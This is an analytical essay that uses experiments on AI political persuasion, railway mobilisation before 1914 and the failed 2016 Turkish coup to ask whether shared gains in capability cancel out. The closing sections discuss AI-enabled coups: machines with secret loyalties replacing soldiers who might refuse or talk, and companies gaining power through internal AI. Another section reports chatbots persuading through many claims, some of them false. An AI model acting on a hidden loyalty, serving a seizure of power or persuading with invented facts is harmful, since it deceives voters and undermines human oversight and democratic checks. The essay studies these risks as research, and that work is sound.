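| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI system that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. The coaching helped by about one point, which could have been chance.

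The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the coached debaters matched them. A campaign therefore can't keep up with an opponent's AI system by training its staff, but it can rent a similar system.

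In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The donation effect had also disappeared. These experiments tested opinions on policies, which are probably easier to change than a vote for a party, so the 12.9-point effect is not an estimate of how much a candidate's vote would rise.

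### Two persuaders at once

Many participants in these experiments had several conversations, but in each one a single persuader argued for one side. The same is true of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), in which chatbots from four companies argued for immigration and against a higher minimum wage. These designs measure what a campaign would gain if its opponent had nothing comparable, but not how much of that gain would remain if the same voter then talked to the opponent's chatbot.

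*LLM Wardens* (2026) comes closer to a contest because it adds a second AI system to the conversation to guard against manipulation by the first. But the warden is meant to protect the user's own judgement, not to win the user over to the opposite view.

Earlier research gives some reason to expect two opposing persuaders to cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman cite findings that hearing both sides of a debate limited, and often eliminated, the effect of how an issue was presented. But AI systems seem to persuade by supplying many factual claims, and these may not cancel in the same way. The side with more material could keep an advantage, or people could remember whichever chatbot they spoke to last.

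### Money, trust and easy claims

A contest can become more expensive even if the result stays the same. Obama and McCain spent about $366 million on television ads in 2008, or about $170 for each vote they changed, by Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate. If they had agreed to run the same, smaller amount of advertising, neither would have gained on the other, and their donors would have saved a lot of money. Neither could safely cut back alone, because each additional ad seems to have about as much effect as the one before.

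Some of this spending may help voters. Between 2006 and 2018, voters exposed to more ads were better able to say where candidates for Congress stood. But Spenkuch and Toniatti looked for signs that ads gave people useful information, such as higher turnout among independents who saw more of them, and found none. AI systems could also make persuasion cheaper, which Hackenburg and colleagues think might help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. The saving could disappear if everyone then sends more messages.

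The evidence on trust is more indirect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the other party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade weakened its effect by at least two points on each of 60 British policy issues. If each party warns voters about the other's chatbots, both parties' chatbots may become less persuasive, and people may also start to dismiss accurate information. However, people can be suspicious of one chatbot without losing trust more generally.

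Arguing with an AI system can even reduce hostility towards political opponents. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people defended their own opinion against an AI system that took the other side, and others argued against their own opinion. Hostility fell further in the first group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A classroom-style debate is much gentler than an election, so this is weak evidence that rival campaigns would have the same effect.

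The third worry, that some claims are easier to make persuasive, has the strongest support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People whose persuader made more false claims were hardly more likely to think it had lied. This gives a campaign willing to invent facts an advantage that an honest opponent can't copy without lying too. Negative messages may also have an advantage. Bird and Peress found that negative ads were more effective than positive ones in presidential primaries from 2000 to 2016.

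However, some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders, and ordinary political advocacy is often misleading. Both parties can also run negative ads. The advantage for false claims would shrink if the companies supplying the systems insisted on accuracy, or if opponents could expose errors before people voted.

### Answers to the four questions

Campaigns persuaded people long before they had computers, and AI systems mostly let them do more of it. AI might, however, make persuasion feasible on a much larger scale. Human canvassers would need about 2.3 million hours to hold a fourteen-minute conversation with each of ten million voters, whereas AI systems could hold many of those conversations at once. But somebody would still have to get the voters to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. Automated influence campaigns, in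 which groups of AI agents post their own messages, may avoid this difficulty.

Both major American parties obtained television advertising and voter targeting, although one was sometimes ahead for an election or two. Both could probably also rent AI models that are good at persuasion, but a supplier could favour one party by choosing which positions its model will argue for.

*Did counter-action improve equally?* Campaigns can answer an ad with an ad, and usually have. Warnings weaken AI persuasion, but people are poor at noticing false claims, and a correction after election day comes too late to change the vote.

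If both campaigns gain equally, the winner should rarely change unless the race is already close. Donors may still pay more, and voters may believe more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both campaigns depend on the same few AI companies, those companies could gain influence over the election even though neither campaign gains an advantage.

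## Railway mobilisation before 1914, when every army could plan at scale

Mobilisation meant turning a peacetime army into a wartime one by calling up reservists, equipping them and moving everyone to the frontier. Railways, the telegraph and permanent planning staffs had made it possible to do this with millions of men in a few weeks. Prussia learned how before its rivals did, and by 1914 every great power in Europe had its own system. A government that wants a war can choose when it starts, whereas both parties in an election know the date in advance. By 1914 many European generals believed that a lead of a day or two in mobilising could decide a war.

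### Two million men on a timetable

In April 1866, when Prussia was close to war with Austria, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, compared how long each side would need to get ready. In *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, he expected five railway lines to bring the Prussian army to the border in 25 days. Austria had only one line to Bohemia, and he thought it would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men there. He wanted Prussia to decide on war before Austria did, preferably right away.

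King Wilhelm I hesitated to mobilise because he did not want to look like the aggressor. Austria ordered full mobilisation on 27 April, as William E. Welsh recounts for the Warfare History Network, and Prussia called up its reserves only on 12 May. By Moltke's figures, Prussia would still be ready on about 6 June, five days ahead of Austria. Prussia's railways carried 197,000 men and 55,000 horses in 21 days, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and Prussia won the war in seven weeks. Its infantry also had a faster-firing rifle, so the railways do not fully explain the victory.

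Moving an army by train took a great deal of preparation. Moltke's general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime, treated railways as part of the army. Prussian soldiers practised loading and unloading wagons, and in 1859 one army corps completed a trial mobilisation in 29 days. Weapons and Warfare describes how a report by Daniel McCallum, who had run the North's railways in the American Civil War, helped persuade the Prussians to reorganise their own. Moltke set up a central committee of civil and military officials in Berlin and gave each major east–west line a commission under military control.

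*Railroads Mobilization* describes the complete military timetable that the German staff had in place by 1914. The staff revised it every year, and it would replace the ordinary timetable as soon as mobilisation began. On a double track, a train could leave every 20 minutes, or 72 times a day. On a single track, the interval was 40 minutes because returning trains used the same line. Trains ran at only 30 kilometres an hour on the main lines to leave time for breakdowns and delays. In autumn 1913, the railway department began calculating a version at 40 kilometres an hour, but it had not finished when the war began. The order to mobilise went out by telegraph, and officials in each city opened their sealed instructions and put the plan into effect.

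Running the trains slowly was sensible because the German plan included about 11,000 of them. If each independently had a 99.9% chance of running on time, the chance of all of them running on time would be about one in 60,000.

The table shows how quickly the scale grew. The 1870 figure comes from HistoryNet and covers French railways in the year France went to war with Prussia and its German allies. The 1914 figure comes from a Cologne newspaper, as reported in the Evening Post's *German Mobilisation* (1914).

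| War | Troops moved by rail | Time | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1866, Prussia | 197,000 | 21 days | about 9,000 |
| 1870, France | about 300,000 | three weeks | about 14,000 |
| 1914, Germany (western front only) | about 2,000,000 | 19 days | about 105,000 |

*Railroads During Mobilization* gives a similar total of 2,070,000 men for 1914, along with 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of material. One bridge at Cologne carried 2,150 trains, roughly ten minutes apart. At the pace Moltke had expected from Austria in 1866, assembling two million men would have taken more than a year.

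In 1870 France moved more men by rail than Prussia had in 1866, in about the same time, but still lost the war. Railway capacity alone was therefore not enough to win.

### The rivals catch up

Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, described the railway rivalry between France and Germany as arguably more important than the better-known naval race between Germany and Britain. He thought it had accelerated international competition but had not led directly to war. Davie, in *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, notes that by 1914 France had more railway lines to its armies' assembly areas than Germany had across the Rhine. Even Britain, which had no land border with a rival, prepared secret railway timetables for an expeditionary force, work that *A fruitful collaboration* traces from 1910 to 1914.

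Russia remained slower. It had 13 railway tracks to its western borderlands, only eight of which could carry trains in both directions at once, while Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 connections on their side. Russia needed a month or more to assemble its armies, at least twice as long as its opponents, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014). But Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014) reports that Russia could run at least 260 trains a day to the areas where its troops were gathering, compared with 153 for Austria-Hungary.

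Germany planned to defeat France first and then turn east, which depended on Russia mobilising slowly, so Russian railway building was alarming. Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable?*, described the years before 1914 as a railway race, and German leaders talked as if they were about to lose it. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collected many of their remarks. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had completed its strategic railways in Poland. Russia also planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years. In May 1914, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the general staff, reportedly proposed provoking a war soon, while Germany could still win it.

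A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. Bethmann Hollweg admitted during the First World War that it had been one "in a certain sense". The Russian improvements would have made the two sides more equal, but that prospect gave Germany a reason to fight before Russia finished them. Even if an ability would be harmless once everybody had it, the years when rivals are catching up may be dangerous.

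### What a day was worth

In June 1914, an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria, with German support, prepared to attack Serbia, and Russia prepared to defend it. As the crisis grew, generals in several capitals warned their governments against mobilising late.

Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. A Russian general feared that his country might lose the war before it had time to draw its sword. The younger Moltke told Austria that every hour of delay made things worse. However, the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought at one point that Germany could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia, since it would still finish first.

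A head start is valuable only if the other side doesn't notice it right away. In 1912, Austria had mobilised near the Russian border without Russian intelligence finding out, and Russia's leaders did not want to be caught again. They also hoped to keep their own mobilisation secret, but on 31 July 1914 the German ambassador dismayed officials at the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters that were calling up reservists all over the city.

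Van Evera estimated that governments usually detected a rival's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond in a day or two, so starting first gained them two to four days at most. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July 1914. Germany had reliable confirmation by 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Because generals thought even a day mattered, Van Evera concluded that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", meaning that governments acted partly to stop their rivals from acting first.

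### A burglar on the stairs

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) introduces a theory of surprise attack with the example of a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling later included the paper in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

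A small game shows how a shared gain in ability can make such a situation worse. Two countries each decide whether to wait or attack. The table gives one country's pay-offs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 2 | 0 |
| **You attack** | 1 | 0.5 |

If you expect your rival to wait, it is better to wait too, because peace is worth 2 to you and a successful attack only 1. Restraint is therefore stable as long as each side is reasonably confident that the other will wait. If you are sure your rival will attack, it is better to attack too, because that is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth nothing. The two choices are equally good when you put the chance of being attacked at two in three.

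Now suppose that both countries become better at moving armies, so that attacking a rival who waits is worth 3. That is more than the 2 each country gets if both wait, and attacking is still the better choice against a rival who attacks. Both countries therefore attack and get 0.5 each, so neither gains on the other and both do worse than if they had waited. Schelling (1980) noted that attack becomes the better choice for both sides whenever winning a war is worth more than peace.

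Restraint weakens well before the pay-off from attacking first reaches 2. If that pay-off rises from 1 to 1.5, a one in two chance of being attacked is enough to justify striking first. At 1.9, a one in six chance is enough, and at 2 the last reason for restraint disappears. The two countries here are equal throughout, whereas the sudden change described in OpenAI's paper on international security came from a disparity between two countries.

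Schelling also asked whether fear would keep growing because each side fears the other's fear. He found that this doesn't happen between two calm players who both know how likely the other is to attack irrationally. The risk either makes one of them attack at once or makes no difference. Fear can grow, however, if a frightened player is more likely to shoot by accident, or if each side responds to danger by making its warning system more sensitive, which produces more false alarms.

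Something like this seems to have happened in France in 1914. A dispatch that reached Paris on 28 July convinced Joffre that Germany had been secretly preparing for at least seven days. The earliest German measures that Van Evera dates are from 29 July, so this was probably a false alarm.

Better warning can also restore restraint. Suppose a first attack is worth 3 if it surprises the rival and otherwise 0.5, the same as when both sides attack. If surprise works half the time, attacking a rival who waits is worth 1.75 on average, which is less than the 2 from peace. Attacking is better only if surprise works more than 60% of the time. Schelling concluded that a country may benefit from paying for its rival's alarm system. He compared this to two suspicious business partners who each put a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise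 they can't do business.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom cites Schelling in describing a danger he calls "safe first strike", in which powerful states could devastate civilisation and ordinary motives would give them good reasons to do it. This differs from the danger of inventions that might let almost anyone destroy a city, which would come from the few people who wanted to.

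Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a wider area. Whoever struck first would survive fairly unharmed, so fear alone might start a war, as in the table above. He then supposes that conquest also brings large economic gains, which would correspond to raising the pay-off from 1 to 3.

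Railway mobilisation fits parts of this description, since Bostrom counts organisational techniques as technology. But he uses "devastation" only for events at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. The First World War killed about 1% of the population. Striking first was also unsafe in 1914, although many generals thought it was safe.

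### Why the quick victory never came

When both sides get faster-firing guns, the shared gain doesn't change the larger force's relative advantage in bullets fired. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, missed this when he argued that better guns helped the attacker. He calculated that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. But the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders in both cases. Foch also ignored how much harder it is to hit men in a trench than men running towards it.

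Van Evera lists railways alongside machine guns and barbed wire among the inventions that strengthened the defence. A retreating army moved closer to its own railways, while the advancing army left its own behind and often found the tracks ahead damaged. A train travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could carry reinforcements 150 kilometres in five hours, but infantry would need about a week to march that far. In late August and early September 1914, France moved troops by rail from its eastern frontier towards Paris, where they helped stop the Germans at the Marne.

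The need for supplies slowed the attackers further. Figures from Weapons and Warfare imply that one German army of 260,000 men needed about 555 tons of rations a day, plus over 800 tons of feed for its horses. Horses pulled most supplies beyond the last working station. Armies could therefore bring millions of men to the frontier but couldn't move them quickly through enemy country. Van Evera thought the German plan came close to success only because France also began by attacking.

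### Whether the timetables took over

Van Evera argued that this mistaken faith in attack helped to cause the war by making a few days' lead seem decisive and persuading planners that a large, early offensive was the safest plan. He drew on the political scientist Jack Snyder's research into biases in French, German and Russian war planning. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor went further. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* summarises his view that stopping a mobilisation once it had begun would throw the whole process into disorder.

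Two events support Taylor's argument. On 28 July, Russia's leaders announced that they would mobilise against Austria alone, as a limited warning. Their generals then told them that they had no plan for this, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways if Russia later had to mobilise against Germany. The leaders decided to mobilise against both countries. On 1 August, the Kaiser asked to send the German army east instead of west, and the younger Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised."

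The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose article is at the centre of *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis and Trachtenberg, 2017), is the best-known critic of the idea that plans took the decision out of leaders' hands. Some of Van Evera's own evidence supports Trachtenberg. Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew about the general one, so a more flexible Russian timetable might not have prevented the war. One of the Russian generals who opposed partial mobilisation later said they had known that war with Germany was inevitable. Van Evera also thought these generals had probably left out a partial plan because they considered it dangerous, and there are suggestions that they exaggerated how hard it would be to improvise one. If so, the generals chose to keep the timetable inflexible.

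The National Archives adds that Europe's alliances might explain the war better, with the railways as a catalyst. The alliances would have drawn other countries in even if mobilisation had been slower, though governments would then have had more time to negotiate.

It seems likely that the plans made stopping halfway much harder but did not force any government to fight. Schelling made a similar point in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026). Stopping mobilisation was dangerous as well as difficult, because a government that halted its trains while its rival's were still running might be defenceless within days.

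### Answers for 1914

*Was the action infeasible before?* Putting two million men on one frontier in less than three weeks seems to have been impossible without railways and the staff work that went with them. Napoleon led about half a million men into Russia in 1812, but he needed months to assemble them.

All the great powers could plan large-scale mobilisation by rail, but some could mobilise faster than others. Germany could hope to use the weeks before Russia was ready, and feared losing them. A lead of a few weeks mattered a great deal because Germany's planned campaign against France was also supposed to take only weeks.

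Railways helped defenders even more than attackers, because trains could bring defenders to a threatened place faster than attackers could march there. This prevented a quick victory but not the war. The obvious response to a rival's mobilisation was to mobilise too, which looked to the rival exactly like preparation for an attack. Election campaigns do not face this problem when they answer one advertisement with another.

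The balance between the two alliances changed little at first, and by the end of 1914 the western front was hardly moving. Almost everyone was much worse off, because governments could now keep sending millions of men to a front where neither side could win quickly. About nine million soldiers died. The monarchies of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which had all mobilised hoping to become safer, had fallen by the end of 1918.

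## The failed Turkish coup of 2016 and the limits on secret coordination

A coup d'état is a sudden, illegal seizure of power, usually by part of the armed forces. A government can mobilise its army openly, but officers planning a coup have to organise in secret, inside the institution best able to stop them. They need enough people to carry out the plan, and each person they recruit may reveal it, refuse to take part or change sides. If AI systems could do the work of those people, some plots that are hopeless today might become feasible. During the attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016, one man revealed the plot, several important people refused to take part, and the attempt failed within hours.

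### The night of 15 July

The plotters had support in the air force, army aviation and parts of the army, navy and gendarmerie, according to *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018). The Turkish general staff later said that 8,651 soldiers had taken part, about 1.5% of the armed forces. Prosecutors charged 99 of the country's 356 generals and admirals, though not all were necessarily guilty, and named 221 suspected plotters when trials began in March 2017. Far fewer people knew the plan than took part, since the conscripts apparently thought they were on a training exercise.

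That afternoon, an army helicopter pilot known as Major H.A. went to the headquarters of MİT, Turkey's intelligence agency. He said a colonel had told him to expect a night flight to seize the agency's director, Hakan Fidan. MİT had received many false warnings of coups, so its officers questioned him at length. At about 6.15 p.m. Fidan met the chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, and the commanders grounded army aviation and halted tank movements. They also sent a general to inspect the pilot's base, but he saw nothing unusual.

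The plotters had meant to confront Akar at 2.30 the next morning. According to prosecutors, one of them saw Fidan enter Akar's office, and they started that evening instead, when the streets would be full of people who could resist. They were already short of time, because a military council was due to meet in early August and might dismiss as many as 130 generals. Like some German leaders in 1914, they seem to have acted partly because they expected to be weaker later.

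The plotters had assumed, without evidence, that Akar would lead them. Shortly before 9 p.m. they seized him at gunpoint, took him to an air base and asked him to read a statement on television. He refused. At 11.30 p.m. soldiers forced a newsreader at the state broadcaster to announce, without naming a leader, that the armed forces had taken over. The prime minister had already told another channel by telephone that the government would resist. Soon after midnight President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared live on CNN Türk, on a smartphone that the presenter held up to the camera, and called people into the streets. At 1.30 a.m. the commander of the army in Istanbul denounced the coup on television.

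Crowds confronted the tanks. Some soldiers fired on the crowds, but many conscripts shot into the air, and a few handed over their weapons. By about 6 a.m. tank crews in Istanbul were surrendering. According to the later indictment, 250 citizens were killed.

It is unclear how close the plot came to succeeding. DW suggested that the night might have gone quite differently if the helicopter team sent after Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier, but by Hale's timings, the team missed him by about an hour and a half.

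### A genuine coup with a disputed author

The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, an Islamic preacher living in Pennsylvania. Gülen denied it and suggested that Erdoğan might have staged the attempt himself. Hale thought a connection with Gülen's movement was hard to deny, since some of the plotters admitted belonging to it. Akar said that one of his captors offered to put him in touch with Gülen. But Hale thought that many secular officers had almost certainly joined too, and that the plotters could conceivably have acted without Gülen's direction. Much of this evidence comes from prosecutors, captured officers and commanders who had to explain their own conduct.

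*Mission Implausible* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the coup researchers Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, argues that the attempt was real but that one can reject much of the official account. The doubtful parts include the death toll, the guilt of many thousands of people whom the government arrested or dismissed, and the accusation against Gülen.

Powell and Ben Hammou's best argument against a staged coup is that too many people would have had to keep the secret. A few people can fake an arson attack, but a fake coup would have needed scores of soldiers willing to risk death or life in prison. Powell and Ben Hammou also warned against treating the plotters' blunders as evidence that the coup was fake. Muammar Gaddafi and his fellow plotters got lost on their way to seize power in Libya in 1969 and still succeeded, so incompetence alone doesn't explain what happened in Turkey.

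### Backing the likely winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offered a better explanation in *Seizing Power*, a 2014 book that Anderson (2016) recommended while the Turkish attempt was still under way. Its main case is Ghana, where Singh interviewed officers who had been on both sides of several coups. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most of them told him that they chose the side more likely to win, because they wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

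Singh also compiled a list of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. He tested whether coups work like battles or like elections and found both ideas inadequate. He instead treated coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

Suppose a commander doesn't care who governs. He would lose his job if he stayed loyal to a government that fell, and joining a coup that failed would be three times as bad for him. He is better off joining only if he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of success. The result can therefore depend on what the commanders expect, even if the army and its opinions of the government are the same. If they all expect the coup to fail, nobody joins and it fails, but if they all expect it to succeed, they join and it succeeds.

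A minority can win this way. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who worked on Forethought's report on AI and coups, imagines a plotter with a tenth of the army. The plotter occupies important buildings and announces that the whole army supports him. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they don't know that their colleagues do too, and asking is dangerous.

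Singh's figures fit this account. He calculated that almost 70% of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by majors and colonels and under 30% of those led by lower ranks. A general can pass off a coup as an order from the top. The Turkish plotters included many generals, but once Akar and the other top commanders had refused, they had nobody whose appearance on television would have made success look certain.

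Better communications for everyone had also made the plotters' task harder. In 1960, 40 or 50 Turkish officers took over the government by capturing the main buildings in Ankara and the country's only radio station. Turkey had no television then, and most of the prime minister's supporters lived in villages where he could not reach them. By 2016 the plotters had encrypted messaging, but the country also had private television channels and millions of smartphones. Most people start out expecting the government to survive, so a government that can still speak to them usually has less persuading to do than the rebels.

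It is harder to tell from success rates whether plotters have become more skilled. Hale noted that a larger share of coups has succeeded as coups have become rarer, and took this as a sign that plotters had learned from experience. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, disagrees on both points. He argues that the success rate has stayed near one half because plotters move only when the odds justify the risk of hanging. Suppose they require an even chance. A plot would then go ahead if better planning raised its chance of success from 40% to 50%. There would be more coups, but the success rate could stay the same.

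*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) tries to use a statistical model to estimate separately the attractions of a coup, the strength of the government and the quality of the participants' information. In principle, these estimates could show whether a new technology leads to more attempts or makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

### Enough people to act, few enough to keep quiet

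Suppose that each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance each month of giving it away, by talking or by making a mistake. If *n* people know and their risks are independent, the chance of a leak within a month is 1 − 0.99^*n*. For ten people this is about 10%, and for a hundred it is 63%. Over six months, the chances rise to 45% and more than 99%.

At the same rate, 45 plotters, about as many as in 1960, would have a 36% chance of a leak each month. If all 221 suspects named in 2017 had known about the 2016 plot, the chance would have been 89%. The 1% rate is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a larger army may be harder to overthrow from within. Plotters need more recruits to control it, and any of them might go to the authorities.

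The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure how readily secrets leak in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). If *n* people know a secret and each has an annual chance *p* of exposing it, his formula gives the chance of exposure within *t* years as 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)). He estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out, including the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. The estimate most favourable to conspirators was about four in a million. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

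The formula understates the danger of exposure for very large groups. Because the term 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* can never exceed 1, a secret known to everyone on Earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. With independent risks throughout, as in the simpler calculation, the moon-landing secret would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 1.8 years instead of 3.7. The estimate of *p*, however, overstates the danger because Grimes based it only on secrets that came out. Including any secrets that stayed hidden would have lowered it.

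His figure is also a poor guide to coups. At four in a million, a plot with 221 members would have less than a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, and intelligence services would hardly ever hear of one. Members of a coup plot know they may soon have to kill or die, and the state pays people to look for them. Their leak rate must be far higher, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Secret coordination depends on how much members know about one another, as well as on how many there are. The economists Mariagiovanna Baccara and Heski Bar-Isaac model this trade-off in *How to Organize Crime* (2008), which *When Coups Win* cites. Shared knowledge helps members trust each other, but it also lets the authorities learn more from each person they catch. Depending on the circumstances, the best compromise may be a hierarchy or a set of small, separate cells.

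Secrecy makes an organisation less efficient. The team sent to capture Erdoğan evidently didn't know what was happening in the rest of Turkey, and left hours after the coup had begun. It is unclear whether deliberate secrecy or the rushed start caused this.

### Better plans and fewer accomplices

AI could help a coup by producing a better plan or by replacing people who might refuse or talk. People often conflate these uses, but Davidson separates them in the AXRP interview. His first concern is that a head of state could gain a strategic advantage by having powerful AI and denying it to opponents. Because this advantage is relative, it should shrink if the opponents get equally good advice.

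Better planning might have helped the Turkish plotters with their timing, but it would not by itself have made Akar agree to lead them or made conscripts willing to shoot civilians. An adviser might have warned them that Akar was likely to refuse, which would have given them a more accurate view of their chances but not a general to lead the coup.

Davidson's second concern is that AI could make such people unnecessary. Today, even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this limit if robots and AI systems loyal to one person replaced soldiers and civil servants. Strikes would then lose much of their force. A company could also develop weapons without human employees who might alert the public. Equal access to good advice would not cancel out these advantages, because an opposition party using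 the same model would not control the army's robots.

Replacing people with robots would also make refusals less independent. When soldiers decide independently, each one is another point where the plan can fail, so a large force given an illegal order will probably include some who refuse. Robots running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. This can also work against the plotters. A rule that reliably makes the software refuse illegal orders would stop every copy, and an auditor who found a hidden loyalty in one copy would know that the others had it too.

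Forethought recommends both rules and audits of this kind, but warns that a secret loyalty could be very hard to detect. Davidson thinks controlling 10% of the machines could be enough for a plotter if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, for much the same reason that a tenth of an army can be enough today.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when Forethought published its report. The robots and automated officials would also have to be in place already. An army is unlikely to replace its soldiers overnight, and the people who order, install and maintain the machines could refuse or talk as well. But they might do this work years before anyone planned a coup, believing it was ordinary modernisation.

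AI companies could automate their own work sooner. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. They fear that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing, and recommend that companies tell selected staff and government agencies what their internal systems can do. These disclosures would partly replace the warnings that human employees might otherwise have given.

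### Secrets that nobody betrays

A plot with fewer accomplices is safer only if each one doesn't become much easier to expose. The table compares a large plot with a smaller one whose members face better detection. It assumes, as before, that the members' risks of exposure are independent.

| People who know | Monthly chance that each exposes the plot | Chance of exposure within a month |
|---|---|---|
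| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |

If AI reduces the number of people who must know about a plot from a hundred to ten, but also makes each of them ten times as likely to be exposed, the gains cancel almost exactly. If detection improved only fivefold, the plotters would be better off than before. A plotter acting alone would face a 10% monthly risk of exposure even after the tenfold improvement.

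We don't know whether detection could improve that much, but Pruet and colleagues consider a possible "fall of secrecy". They distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a private meeting, from technological secrets, such as how a weapon works. A social secret normally comes out because someone talks or eavesdrops. AI might instead infer it from patterns in people's behaviour and other information that nobody tried to protect. In the extreme case, it could roughly reconstruct a discussion that no one had leaked. A plot's risk of exposure would then depend less on its members' loyalty to one another.

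However, Pruet and colleagues point out that AI could make some secrets harder to discover. Important scientific work might be done inside a small data centre, where rivals would see almost nothing. The same shared gain in AI could therefore expose a conspiracy of officers who travel and talk to each other, but not one in which machines do most of the work.

An intelligence service can also identify a network's members without learning their plans. Hale reports that MİT penetrated ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that Gülen's followers used, and by May 2016 had identified close to 40,000 suspected members, including 600 military personnel. When members learned that ByLock was no longer safe, they switched to WhatsApp. MİT could read those messages only after the coup, on the phones of people it had detained. It got no clear warning of the attempt from its list of names, and the several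 hours' warning it did get came from one pilot's visit.

Inference would also produce false alarms. Suppose a system screens 400,000 soldiers, 200 of whom are plotters. If it identifies 95% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 190 plotters and almost 4,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in twenty of those flagged would be guilty.

A government that dismissed everyone on the list would break up the plot, but it would do itself serious harm and might create new enemies. Capozza argues that selective terror protects governments but indiscriminate terror topples them. Officers who expect to lose their posts whatever they do have less reason to stay loyal. The Turkish plotters seem to have expected similar dismissals at the August council meeting, though some had probably been plotting already.

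### A familiar action and an untried one

Coups were feasible long before AI, and dozens of Turkish officers carried one out with a single radio station. Better planning would therefore mainly make coups more common or more successful. A coup that needs almost no human supporters would be new. Leaders have always had reason to want one, but they have had no substitute for soldiers and officials.

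In 2016 both sides had aircraft, tanks and smartphones, but the government also had public recognition and most of the chain of command. AI could widen this imbalance, because even if governments and rebels have the same planning software, only a government can openly put robots in its barracks. The most likely user of an automated army is the person who already commands it, so Forethought's hope that rival actors would keep each other in check is weakest here.

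The Turkish government kept up with the plotters in the ways that mattered. It used television and mobile phones to show that it had survived, and MİT's few hours of warning disrupted the plotters' timetable even though nobody yet knew the plan. It is less clear that a government could keep up with plotters who had AI accomplices. Detection would have to become almost ten times as good to offset a fall from a hundred accomplices to ten, and it might do little about work done entirely inside a data centre.

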